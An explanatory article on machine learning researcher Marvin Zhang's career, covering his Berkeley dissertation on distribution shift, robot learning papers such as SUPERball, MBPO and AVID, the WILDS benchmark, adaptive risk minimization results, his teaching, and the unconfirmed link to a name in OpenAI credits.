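# Marvin Zhang: career and research on robot learning and distribution shift

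## Education, teaching and career in the public record

Marvin Zhang is a machine learning researcher who completed a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Zhang's early papers, from 2015 on, were mostly about teaching robots to act. The later ones are about distribution shift, which had already been a problem in the robotics work. A model that does well on its training data often does worse on the data it is given later. Zhang's dissertation, *Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems* (2021), brings together the two bodies of work, and its acknowledgments give the fullest account of how Zhang's career began.

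### The basic ideas

A robot vacuum cleaner is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose its maker wants it to learn where to drive. In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward here might be the amount of dust it picks up. The product of this training is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes (a camera picture, a bump against a chair leg) into an action (turn left, slow down). Zhang writes the goal as finding the policy $\pi^\star$ with the largest expected total reward:

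$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most practical machine learning involves no trial and error. The same maker may want a model that can tell a power cable from the edge of a rug, and may collect thousands of labelled photographs to train it. This is supervised learning, and the ordinary way to do it is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error on the training data:

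$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Each $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, $g_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's guess when its parameters are $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for guessing wrong. The maker cares about the expected error on pictures from customers' homes rather than this training average. The average is a good estimate of that error only if both sets of pictures come from the same distribution.

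A model's training data often differs from the data it encounters in use, a difference called distribution shift. For example, the maker may have taken every photograph in a bright showroom with pale floors, while a customer has a dim hallway with a dark carpet. Low training error then guarantees very little. According to the slides for a Berkeley lecture, *Distribution shift* (2022), Zoubin Ghahramani of Google Brain once called the assumption of matching distributions "the big lie of machine learning". But Zhang notes that many shifts barely affect accuracy, and argues that finding the harmful ones deserves attention alongside the methods for dealing with them.

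Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, before it predicts. Pictures from the customer's hallway have no labels for cables and rugs, but they show that the light is dim and the floor dark, and a program can use them to readjust the model. A second set of slides, *Robustness, invariance, and adaptation* (2022), defines this formally. A standard model is a function $g: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from an input to a label. An adaptive model is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{P}_{\mathbf{x}} \to \mathcal{Y}$, which also takes the distribution the input came from. In practice, a few test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are used to approximate that distribution.

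### From undergraduate research to the PhD

Zhang began research as an undergraduate with Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, and Sergey Levine, both of whom were still involved at the end of Zhang's PhD. In the acknowledgments, Zhang thanks Abbeel for taking Zhang in as an undergraduate looking for research opportunities and later as a PhD student, and calls Levine "my advisor".

The dates help to explain why both names appear. The earliest entry in dblp's *Marvin Zhang*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science, is a 2015 paper on giving robot policies a memory, by Zhang, Levine, Zoe McCarthy, Chelsea Finn and Abbeel. According to L4DC's *Sergey Levine*, a biography from a conference on learning and control, Levine finished a Stanford PhD in 2014 but didn't join the Berkeley faculty until fall 2016. By 2021 Levine was chairing Zhang's dissertation committee. These sources don't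 show when Zhang formally started the PhD.

Zhang has ten conference papers from 2016 to 2022 listed on dblp, not counting preprints of the same papers. Levine is an author of all but one, a paper about teaching. Abbeel and Finn are on four each. Zhang is first author of five, including the papers behind the two methods that take up the second half of the dissertation.

Zhang describes Finn as "a guiding force" on Zhang's first research project and on the last two. This is consistent with the bibliography, where Finn is a co-author of the 2015 paper, is then absent for several years, and appears again in 2020. The last two projects are presumably the two adaptation methods, since Finn is an author of both papers.

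The dissertation's title page lists Levine as committee chair and Abbeel and Jacob Steinhardt as the other members. In the acknowledgments, however, Zhang thanks Abbeel, Steinhardt and Finn as the other members of "my qualifying exams and dissertation committees". Since that phrase covers both committees, Finn probably sat only on the one for the qualifying exam, which Berkeley students take earlier in the PhD.

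Zhang names two more mentors in the same passage. Matt Johnson had perhaps the highest ratio of impact to time of anyone in Zhang's graduate career, according to Zhang. A Matthew J. Johnson is a co-author of a 2019 paper on reinforcement learning. Matt Hoffman hosted Zhang as an intern and, Zhang says, opened up completely new ways of thinking about problems. Zhang does not give the year or company of the internship.

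### The dissertation

Zhang completed the dissertation in Fall 2021. Its argument starts from cases, three of which come from reinforcement learning: a rolling robot whose policy came from a simulator, a learned model of the world that had to predict the results of new policies, and a robot that learned from videos of people. In all three, the researchers knew the source of the distribution shift because the task itself created it. They could reduce the shift using knowledge of the particular problem, and they did not need to make the model accurate under shift as long as the robot did its job.

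Although the dissertation is about general methods, Zhang concludes that handmade fixes are often the most effective. The case for general methods is that handmade fixes don't transfer to other problems. They require expertise in both machine learning and the subject at hand, and in much of supervised learning, accuracy is itself the goal, so nobody can work around it. Zhang's supervised learning examples come from WILDS, a collection of realistic test problems in fields such as medicine and ecology that Zhang helped build.

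The second half of the dissertation therefore turns to general methods, specifically adaptation. Zhang expects adaptation to work because deep networks typically have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, which leaves them room to absorb further information at test time. The dissertation presents two methods, which differ mainly in what they require. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) requires training data from several domains, where a domain is a group of data from one source, such as one hospital or one camera. It trains a model on these domains so that the model learns how to adapt to new ones. Marginal entropy minimization with one test point (MEMO) requires only an already trained model, a single input, and some ways of altering that input that should not change its label.

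Zhang cites two findings that suggest adaptation methods might not be needed. Carefully tuned ERM does about as well as methods designed specifically for unfamiliar domains, and growing evidence shows that larger models trained on more data already handle many common shifts. Zhang treats these findings as reasons to find out where deep networks still fail, and claims only that the new methods merit further study, both alongside existing tools and in combination with them.

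### Teaching

"Nifty Assignments", Zhang's first publication on teaching, dates from the start of Zhang's research career. It is a two-page paper from SIGCSE 2016, a conference on computer science education. dblp lists thirteen authors, including Zhang, Brian Hou and John DeNero.

Zhang very probably taught CS 182, Berkeley's course on deep learning, in spring 2022, the semester after the dissertation. The direct evidence is a student's notes, Vishal Raman's *CS 182 Lecture Notes, Spring 2022* (2022), which have "Professor: Marvin Zhang" at the top of the first page. The official course site, UC Berkeley's *Designing, Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists the lectures without naming an instructor, and the slides on distribution shift and robustness are unsigned.

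Other details fit Raman's attribution. Raman records three guest lectures by Zhang's co-authors: DeNero on machine translation on March 16, Finn on meta-learning (training a model so that it learns new tasks quickly) on April 18, and Levine on reinforcement learning on April 20. The official list of slides has no entry for any of those dates. The March 28 slides also describe real-world shift as the norm and not the exception, in almost the same words as Zhang's abstract. The word "Professor" is weaker evidence of a job title, since students use it for whoever runs the course.

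The dissertation's doubts also appear in the course. The slides for March 30, *Robustness, invariance, and adaptation*, cover several families of methods and end with the caveat that researchers had not fully established what these methods gain over well-tuned ERM. They describe test-time adaptation as promising, particularly in combination with other approaches.

### The name in OpenAI's credits

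The last conference paper listed under Zhang's name in dblp is MEMO, from 2022. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list a "Marvin Zhang" and Andrew Kondrich as co-leads for open-sourcing OpenAI Evals. Evals is a framework for creating and running benchmarks on language models, and it lets users inspect a model's performance sample by sample.

OpenAI also puts the name in seven longer lists:

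- dataset contributions for reinforcement learning and alignment
- model safety
- foundational work on InstructGPT (earlier OpenAI models that follow instructions) and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers
- the Evals library
- infrastructure for evaluations that a model grades
- evaluations of instruction following and of OpenAI's programming interface
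- the content of the blog post and the paper

These lists are alphabetical, so they show what kind of work somebody did and nothing about how much of it.

Only some later OpenAI documents list the name "Marvin Zhang". OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, does not include it. The name does appear in the author list of the 2024 system card for GPT-4o (a system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safety tests), as reproduced in the bibliography of *MIO* (2024), an unrelated paper on multimodal models. The contribution was apparently outside the safety teams this time, because the sections of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that credit safety, preparedness and policy work do not include the name. Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, does not list it among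 the contributors to OpenAI's open-weight models, but the GPT-5 system card lists it as an author, as cited in *Recursive Language Models* (2025).

The Marvin Zhang named in these credits may be the Berkeley researcher, but this is unconfirmed. None of the credits includes a biography, a former affiliation, or the middle name Mengxin, which appears on the dissertation's title page and might have settled the question.

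The circumstantial case that Zhang went to OpenAI is decent. The timing fits, and so does the subject matter, since the GPT-4 credits include reinforcement learning and evaluation. Ashvin Nair and Vitchyr Pong, whom Zhang thanks in the dissertation, both appear in those credits, and the GPT-4o author list includes a Michael Janner, which is also the name of the first author of a 2019 paper with Zhang and Levine. But these names show at most that people from Zhang's circle went to OpenAI, which makes it unsurprising if Zhang did too but isn't evidence that it happened.

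dblp lists no OpenAI reports under Zhang's name, but this is weak evidence either way. OpenAI asks readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)", and an index of personal authors could easily miss a document like that.

### Statements about AI safety

In the introduction to the dissertation, Zhang lists safety, along with performance and fairness, among the things that a harmful distribution shift can threaten. The examples are vision models for self-driving cars that do poorly on night scenes, on traffic signs in bad weather, and on pedestrians with darker skin. Safety here means not hitting people on the road, and Zhang takes no position there on the larger risks that people often mean by "AI safety".

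The CS 182 slides in *Distribution shift* list several reasons to detect unusual inputs, which include switching a system into a cautious mode before a catastrophe, catching hackers, and spotting dangerous new microorganisms. Raman wrote down the same reasons. But they are a lecturer's motivation for a technique, so it would be a stretch to read a personal view of AI risk into them.

The dissertation, dblp record, course material and OpenAI credits contain no interview, public talk or signed statement by Zhang on AI safety. The "model safety" credit for GPT-4 may belong to someone else, and it records an area of work without showing the person's views on it.

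## Experiments with robots and simulations, 2015 to 2020

Trial and error on a real robot is slow, so most of Zhang's robotics papers present methods for learning more from each trial. These methods usually fit a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions. The model is accurate only for actions and situations similar to those in its training data. As the policy improves, the robot takes new actions and reaches new situations, so distribution shift is a normal part of training.

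### Memory, contact and camera images

Robots often need to remember important information that their sensors pick up only once. In the first paper, *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) gave the policy a few extra numbers that it could read and change at every step. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a peg into one of two holes. The policy received the correct hole's position only at the first step, before the arm could move. The policy with memory reached the correct hole both times. A network without memory always went to the same hole, and an LSTM, a standard network with built-in memory, moved the peg to a point between the two holes.

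Contact is a second problem, because the simple linear models that let a robot learn quickly fail when motion changes abruptly, as when a plug meets a socket. *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Chebotar, Hausman et al., 2017), on which Zhang was one of three equal first authors, proposed a method called PILQR. It improves the policy with a linear model, then uses the real trials to correct for what the model failed to predict. By the end of training, a PR2 robot using PILQR inserted a power plug on every attempt, compared with 60% of attempts using the linear model alone.

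Linear models also cannot predict the pixels of a camera image. In *SOLAR*, Zhang, Vikram and colleagues (2018) trained a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers that linear models can predict. A Sawyer robot arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, and its only reward was a person's signal that the mug was there. After about an hour of practice, it left the mug an average of 1.85 cm from the goal. An existing method that predicted images directly averaged 4.50 cm with slightly more practice.

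All three methods limit how much the policy can change in one update, so that the robot stays in states where the fitted model is roughly accurate.

### SUPERball: from simulation to hardware

SUPERball is a prototype for a planetary rover, made of six rigid rods held together by 24 elastic cables. No rod is directly connected to another, so the force of a hard landing spreads through the whole structure. The robot moves by shortening a cable at its base, which changes its shape and tips it onto the next face. Only 12 of the cables have motors, and pulling one cable can deform the entire robot, so it is hard to write a controller by hand.

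Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion*, trained a policy in simulation with guided policy search. In this approach several simple local controllers each learn the task from one starting position, and a single neural network learns to imitate them all. The controllers see the simulator's full state, 96 numbers that include the position and velocity of every rod end. The network sees only what the robot's own sensors could measure. Each round has four steps:

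1. Run the local controllers, or later in training the network, and record what happens.
2. Fit a linear model of the robot's motion to the recordings for each controller.
3. Use that model to improve the controller, while keeping its actions close to the network's.
4. Train the network to produce the improved controllers' actions from sensor readings.

The third step solves

$$p_i \leftarrow \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ell(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \epsilon$$

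where $\ell(\tau)$ is the cost of a run $\tau$ (here, rolling slowly), $\pi_\theta$ is the network, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the controller's actions differ from the network's. The cap $\epsilon$ matters because a controller is a poor teacher if the network cannot copy it.

Small errors build up when the robot rolls for a long time, so the team trained two five-second controllers in sequence, with the second starting where the first stopped. They did this for each of the six faces the robot can rest on, for 12 controllers in all.

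The team prepared the network for the real robot in three ways. They cut its inputs from 36 values to 12 accelerometer readings, because magnetic fields near the test site at NASA's Ames Research Center made the magnetometers unreliable. They also computed a table of about 100 million motor positions that kept every cable within a safe tension limit, and a program replaced each action the network chose with the nearest one in the table. This protected the hardware and stopped the network from learning behaviors that work only in a simulator where cables never break. Finally, they added random errors to the simulated sensor readings and dropped some readings.

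The policy with fewer inputs coped better with sensor noise but worse with low gravity. In simulation, the 12-input policy rolled 24.1 metres in a minute under training conditions, compared with 25.3 for the 36-input policy. With twice the sensor noise, it rolled 18.1 metres, compared with 8.7. At a tenth of Earth's gravity, it rolled only 0.8 metres, compared with 19.5, possibly because accelerometer readings depend on gravity. That is a serious weakness in a planetary rover, although the team planned to train a new policy for each environment.

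The team then ran the 12-input policy on the real SUPERball without any tuning. In three 100-second trials on flat ground, the robot rolled about 12, 9 and 8 metres, and 12 metres was about as far as the network connection allowed. When the team replayed average motor commands from the simulation without sensor feedback, the robot produced no reasonable motion. Friction in the real cables kept the motors from reaching the commanded positions on time, so the robot needed feedback to compensate.

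Three trials are enough to show that the transfer can work, especially since the replayed commands failed completely. They are weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that failed half the time would still succeed in all three trials one time in eight. The real robot also averaged only about a quarter of its simulated speed, though the network limit may have shortened the best trial. The team reported no hardware trials with one of the three measures removed, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

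### MBPO: learning from short predictions

SUPERball's policy came from a simulator that people had written. A robot can also learn its own simulator from experience, but the learned model may be wrong about situations the robot hasn't encountered. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner from the previous section has learned a model of the house without ever going near the stairs. The model may wrongly predict that the robot would find plenty of dust there and wouldn't fall. Training searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find these errors, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

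Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, addressed it with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Michael Janner led the work, and Zhang was the third of four authors. MBPO records real experience and uses it to train a group of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then picks states from the record and simulates $k$ steps from each one under the current policy. These simulations, called rollouts, become training data for soft actor-critic (SAC), an existing algorithm that normally uses no model. Because every rollout starts from a real state, the model's errors can build up over only $k$ steps.

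The paper bounds how far the rewards from these rollouts can mislead. With two of its terms combined into one, the bound is:

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

On the left, $\eta[\pi]$ is the total reward the policy $\pi$ would actually earn on average, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. On the right, $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is the total under the branched rollouts, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error in the situations the new policy encounters. Both $\epsilon$ terms are differences between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

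The first term in the brackets is the error from starting in states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. The second is the error from using the model, and it grows with every step. Lengthening a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps therefore improves the bound only if $\epsilon_{m'} < \gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$. Even the first step improves the bound only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy.

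Janner and colleagues could not prove that it is. Their more cautious bound replaces $\epsilon_{m'}$ with $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, where $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the old policy's data. That sum is always at least twice $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best choice is $k=0$, which means not using the model. To justify using the model, they trained models on one policy's data, tested them on later policies, and found that the error grew more slowly when the models had more training data. The theory explains the trade-off but does not guarantee that the practical algorithm works, and the team tuned $k$ for each task.

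On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC, which uses no model, could not match MBPO even with a similarly high number of training updates. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The team also checked whether the policy was exploiting errors in the model on Hopper, and found that predicted rewards closely tracked real ones.

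Later tests found that this success largely did not extend to another set of tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC on two collections of simulated tasks that use the same physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind Control Suite, with the same settings, it usually did worse, and on six of fifteen tasks it never improved on a random policy. Using only one-step rollouts did not prevent this. On the six failed tasks, the model's error settled above 25%, and above 100% on the hopper tasks. The researchers measured this error on the recorded data used for training, so distribution shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

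Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first concluded that the gap was fundamental, but their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced it to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. First, the model learns to predict states and rewards together, and when their numerical scales differ too much, it learns the rewards badly. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, it predicted rewards close to zero, which left the policy with almost nothing to learn from. Second, the model predicts the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions very uncertain in the same task.

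Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, and it still did well on Gym. The two exceptions were both hopper tasks. The diagnosis relies heavily on the humanoid task and a few training runs, but the same changes also worked on other tasks, which supports it. MBPO's advantage seems real, though it depends on details that the original benchmarks did not reveal.

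### AVID: learning from videos of people

The third study deals with the shift in appearance from a person's arm to a robot's. In *AVID*, Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019) aimed to teach a robot household tasks from videos of a person doing them. Laura Smith led the project, and Zhang, the third author, recalls having "ostensibly mentored" Smith and Nikita Dhawan.

AVID first turns the human images into robot images with CycleGAN, an existing method that needs no matching pairs of pictures. CycleGAN trains one network $G$ to turn human images into robot images and another, $F$, to turn them back. Two further networks learn to tell real images from translated ones, which pushes the translations to look realistic. Realism alone would allow $G$ to output any convincing robot picture, so an extra penalty requires a round trip to restore the original image:

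$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - F(G(x))\rVert_1 + \lVert y - G(F(y))\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $x$ is a human image and $y$ is a robot image. For coffee making, the training data were 30 demonstrations, some footage of a person moving randomly, and images of the robot moving randomly.

Because the translations had flaws, including misplaced grippers and deformed cups, AVID has the robot practise one stage at a time instead of copying whole videos. A person picks out the frames where each stage ends, such as when the cup is in the machine. A classifier trained on the translated frames estimates whether the stage is complete, and its estimate is the reward. When the classifier signals success, a person presses a key to confirm or reject it. Otherwise the robot tries to return to the start of the stage and repeat it. Each task took about an hour of practice and roughly 130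 key presses.

The team then ran ten trials of each method on each task, without human help:

| Method | Learned from | Coffee making | Cup retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Human videos | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Whole translated videos, no stages | Human videos | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| AVID's stages, but planning with predicted images | Human videos | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Time-contrastive networks | Human videos | 0/10 | 0/10 |
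| Behavioral cloning from observation | Images of a remote-controlled robot | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Behavioral cloning | Images and actions of a remote-controlled robot | 9/10 | 4/10 |

AVID's lead over the other methods that used human videos is far too large to be due to chance. Its advantage over behavioral cloning, which imitates recorded actions, is much less certain. If the two methods were equally good at cup retrieval, a gap at least as large as 7 successes against 4 would occur about 37% of the time. Unlike behavioral cloning, AVID could also retry a stage during the test. Coffee making counted as a success if the robot got within 5 cm above the button, from where a pre-programmed movement could always press it.

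### The dissertation's two lessons

Zhang draws two lessons from these studies. The first is that expert knowledge of the particular problem is often the best way to handle distribution shift. The main evidence is SUPERball, where the team based its choice of sensors on knowledge of the magnetic fields and its safety table on knowledge of how the cables behave. AVID is another example. In cup retrieval, the arm kept bumping into the drawer until the team added a stage in which the arm moves out of the way.

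But neither study compared its handmade fixes with a general method for handling shift, so the experiments don't show that those fixes were best. Adding noise is also a fairly general technique, and Zhang notes that later papers had success with a similar idea, varying the colours and textures of simulated scenes. Expert knowledge also worked better for narrowing the problem than for solving it outright. SUPERball's handwritten controller rolled the robot only 10.3 metres a minute in simulation, less than half as far as the learned policies did, and it had previously damaged the real robot.

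The other lesson is that when accuracy under shift is not itself the goal, reducing the shift may be the simplest approach. MBPO is the clearest case, because a model doesn't need to predict 500 steps ahead if one step is enough to train a good policy, though Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's results show that the model still has to be accurate over that one step. AVID avoided many translation errors by using a few frames, but people had to correct the rest by pressing keys. The SUPERball team could reduce the shift by leaving out the magnetometers, but the policy still had to cope with friction in the cables while the robot was rolling.

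## Tests on data from many sources: WILDS and adaptive risk minimization

Zhang turned to general methods for supervised learning, mostly image classification, because handmade fixes like those for SUPERball do not carry over to other problems. Testing general methods requires distribution shifts that hurt a model's performance. Zhang considers many shifts harmless, so the first step was to find realistic shifts that cause harm.

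### WILDS: ten datasets from real applications

Many earlier test sets used artificial shifts, such as changing the colours of handwritten digits, or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. The inputs include wildlife photographs, satellite images, molecules, product reviews and computer code. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led the project, and Zhang was the fifth of 23 authors. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2021.

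WILDS includes only datasets on which an ordinary model did much worse after the shift. The team also tested several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews from new users. These results support Zhang's view that many shifts are harmless. Because WILDS leaves such shifts out, it cannot show how common the harmful ones are.

Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain $d$ with its own distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data are two mixtures of these domains:

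$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ are each domain's share of the data. In domain generalization, the test domains have a share of zero in training. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but the shares change. A domain that is rare in training may be much more common in testing, so researchers usually report accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. Some of the datasets combine both kinds of shift.

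Camelyon17 is an example of unseen domains. The task is to predict whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour, and the domains are five hospitals. A model trained with ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 70.3% from a hospital not used in training. CivilComments is an example of changed proportions. The task is to flag toxic online comments, and the domains are mentions of eight demographic groups. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% for the worst combination of group and correct label, because models can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

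A gap like Camelyon17's could arise partly because the new hospital's slides are harder to read. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked for this by adding some data from the test domains to the training set and testing on the same domains as before. In RxRx1, the model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the domains are separate runs of the laboratory experiment. Accuracy on the test runs was 39.8% when the training set included data from them and 29.9% when it did not, so the new runs were not simply harder.

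The team then tried three existing methods that use domain labels during training. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the model's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs from one domain to another. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the error on the worst training domain instead of the average error:

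$$\min_\theta \max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\left[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

CORAL, IRM and group DRO all beat ERM on CivilComments, where group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but mainly because the team's versions of them sampled rare groups more often. In the team's 25 comparisons on the other nine datasets, a specialized method beat ERM only once, when CORAL scored 32.8 on the wildlife photographs and ERM scored 31.0. Some of the losses were large, such as on RxRx1, where IRM's accuracy was 8.2%.

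### Learning to adapt

CORAL, IRM and group DRO each produce a single fixed model that is used for every domain. That may not be enough for a task like recognizing handwriting, where one person's 2, written with a loop at the bottom, can look exactly like another person's "a". A fixed model gives identical images the same label, so it will be wrong for some writers however well it is trained.

Other handwriting by the same person can show whether an ambiguous character is a 2 or an "a". In the preprint of *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) show one such character along with 49 others by the same writer. The writer's other 2s have no loop, and their other "a"s have the same shape as the ambiguous character. An ERM model classified it as a 2. A model trained with ARM made the same mistake when it adapted to only two unlabelled images, but it correctly classified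 the character as an "a" when it adapted to all 50, also unlabelled.

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, the final version from the NeurIPS conference in 2021, train a model specifically to make use of such batches. Zhang, Henrik Marklund and Nikita Dhawan contributed equally to the paper. The training objective is:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_z}\left[\mathbb{E}_{p_{xy|z}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(g_{\theta'}(x_k),\, y_k\big)\right]\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K; \phi)$$

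As in ERM, $g$ is the model that predicts labels, $\theta$ is its parameters, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong guess. The new part is $h$, an adaptation procedure with parameters $\phi$ of its own. It takes $\theta$ and a batch of $K$ unlabelled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and produces adapted parameters $\theta'$. The distribution $p_z$ picks a training domain $z$, with equal chances for each, and $p_{xy|z}$ picks inputs and their labels $y_k$ from within that domain. One training step works as follows:

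1. Pick a training domain at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw $K$ examples from it and set the labels aside.
3. Use $h$ and the unlabelled inputs to turn $\theta$ into $\theta'$.
4. Predict the labels with $\theta'$, and measure the error against the true ones.
5. Adjust both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce that error.

In practice, each training step uses a few domains at once. After training, the model adapts to a new batch as in the third step and then predicts. Because the error in the fourth step is measured after adaptation, training favors parameters that adapt well, even if they would predict badly without adapting.

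ARM is a form of meta-learning that treats each domain as a small practice problem. Most meta-learning methods adapt the model using a few labelled examples of the new problem. They have to measure its error on different examples, since the model could otherwise memorize the labels. ARM adapts the model without labels, so it can use the same $K$ examples to adapt the model and to measure its error.

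Unlabelled inputs help a model adapt only if the distribution of inputs in a domain, $p_x$, is related to the rule that links inputs to labels there, $p_{y|x}$. Zhang and colleagues cite Blanchard and co-authors, who proved that if $p_x$ always determines $p_{y|x}$, the best adaptive model does as well in almost every domain as a model made for that domain alone. The theorem would not apply if two writers' pages looked identical but they used the same shapes for different letters. It also assumes that the model knows $p_x$ exactly, whereas 50 characters give only a rough idea of someone's handwriting.

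### Three versions of ARM

The team built three versions, which differ in how $h$ works. All three are deliberately simple extensions of existing methods.

ARM-CML uses a second network, the context network, to summarize the batch. This network turns each input into a vector $c_k$, and the method averages these vectors across the batch to get a context, $c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k$. The main network receives each image together with $c$. For handwriting, $c$ could record how the writer tends to form letters, though what it contains depends on training.

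ARM-BN uses batch normalization, a kind of layer that many image networks already have. It rescales each internal value $a$ by the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of such values:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ordinarily, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from batches that mix domains during training, and from a stored average once the model is in use. An existing method, BN adaptation, computes them from the test batch instead. If all the pictures from the robot vacuum cleaner's hallway are dim, subtracting the hallway's own mean can cancel some of the dimness. ARM-BN also computes them from the test batch, but it trains on batches from one domain at a time, so the network learns to work with this kind of rescaling.

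ARM-LL learns a substitute for the error it cannot measure. A small loss network $f_{\text{loss}}$ turns the model's output for each input into a single number, and the model takes one step of size $\alpha$ to make those numbers smaller:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \lVert v \rVert_2, \qquad v_k = f_{\text{loss}}\big(g_\theta(x_k); \phi\big)$$

Training adjusts the loss network so that this step also reduces the true error. The idea comes from a method for teaching robots to imitate people.

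### Results on four image test sets

Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees, and each of the 14 rotations is a domain. All 14 appear in training, but the two rarest have only 108 images each, out of 32,292 training images. FEMNIST consists of digits and letters handwritten by 262 people in the training set and 35 other people in the test set.

The other two sets, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, contain photographs with added damage such as noise, blur or fog. Their creators designed them to test models that had never trained on damaged images. The ARM team instead trained on 56 kinds of damage, counting each severity level separately, and tested on 22 others. A model might train on snow and frost, for example, and be tested on fog.

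The table gives the worst-domain accuracy and then the average accuracy, both in percent and over three training runs. MMD, like CORAL, makes features from different domains more alike. Test-time training adapts a model by having it predict how images have been rotated.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
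| Group DRO | 79.9 / 94.9 | 57.5 / 76.5 | 49.3 / 65.7 | 14.2 / 31.6 |
| MMD | 82.4 / 95.3 | 62.4 / 79.8 | 52.2 / 69.5 | 19.7 / 40.1 |
| BN adaptation | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4 | 68.6 / 84.2 | 61.5 / 71.7 | 27.6 / 37.7 |
| ARM-CML | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM-BN | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
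| ARM-LL | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |

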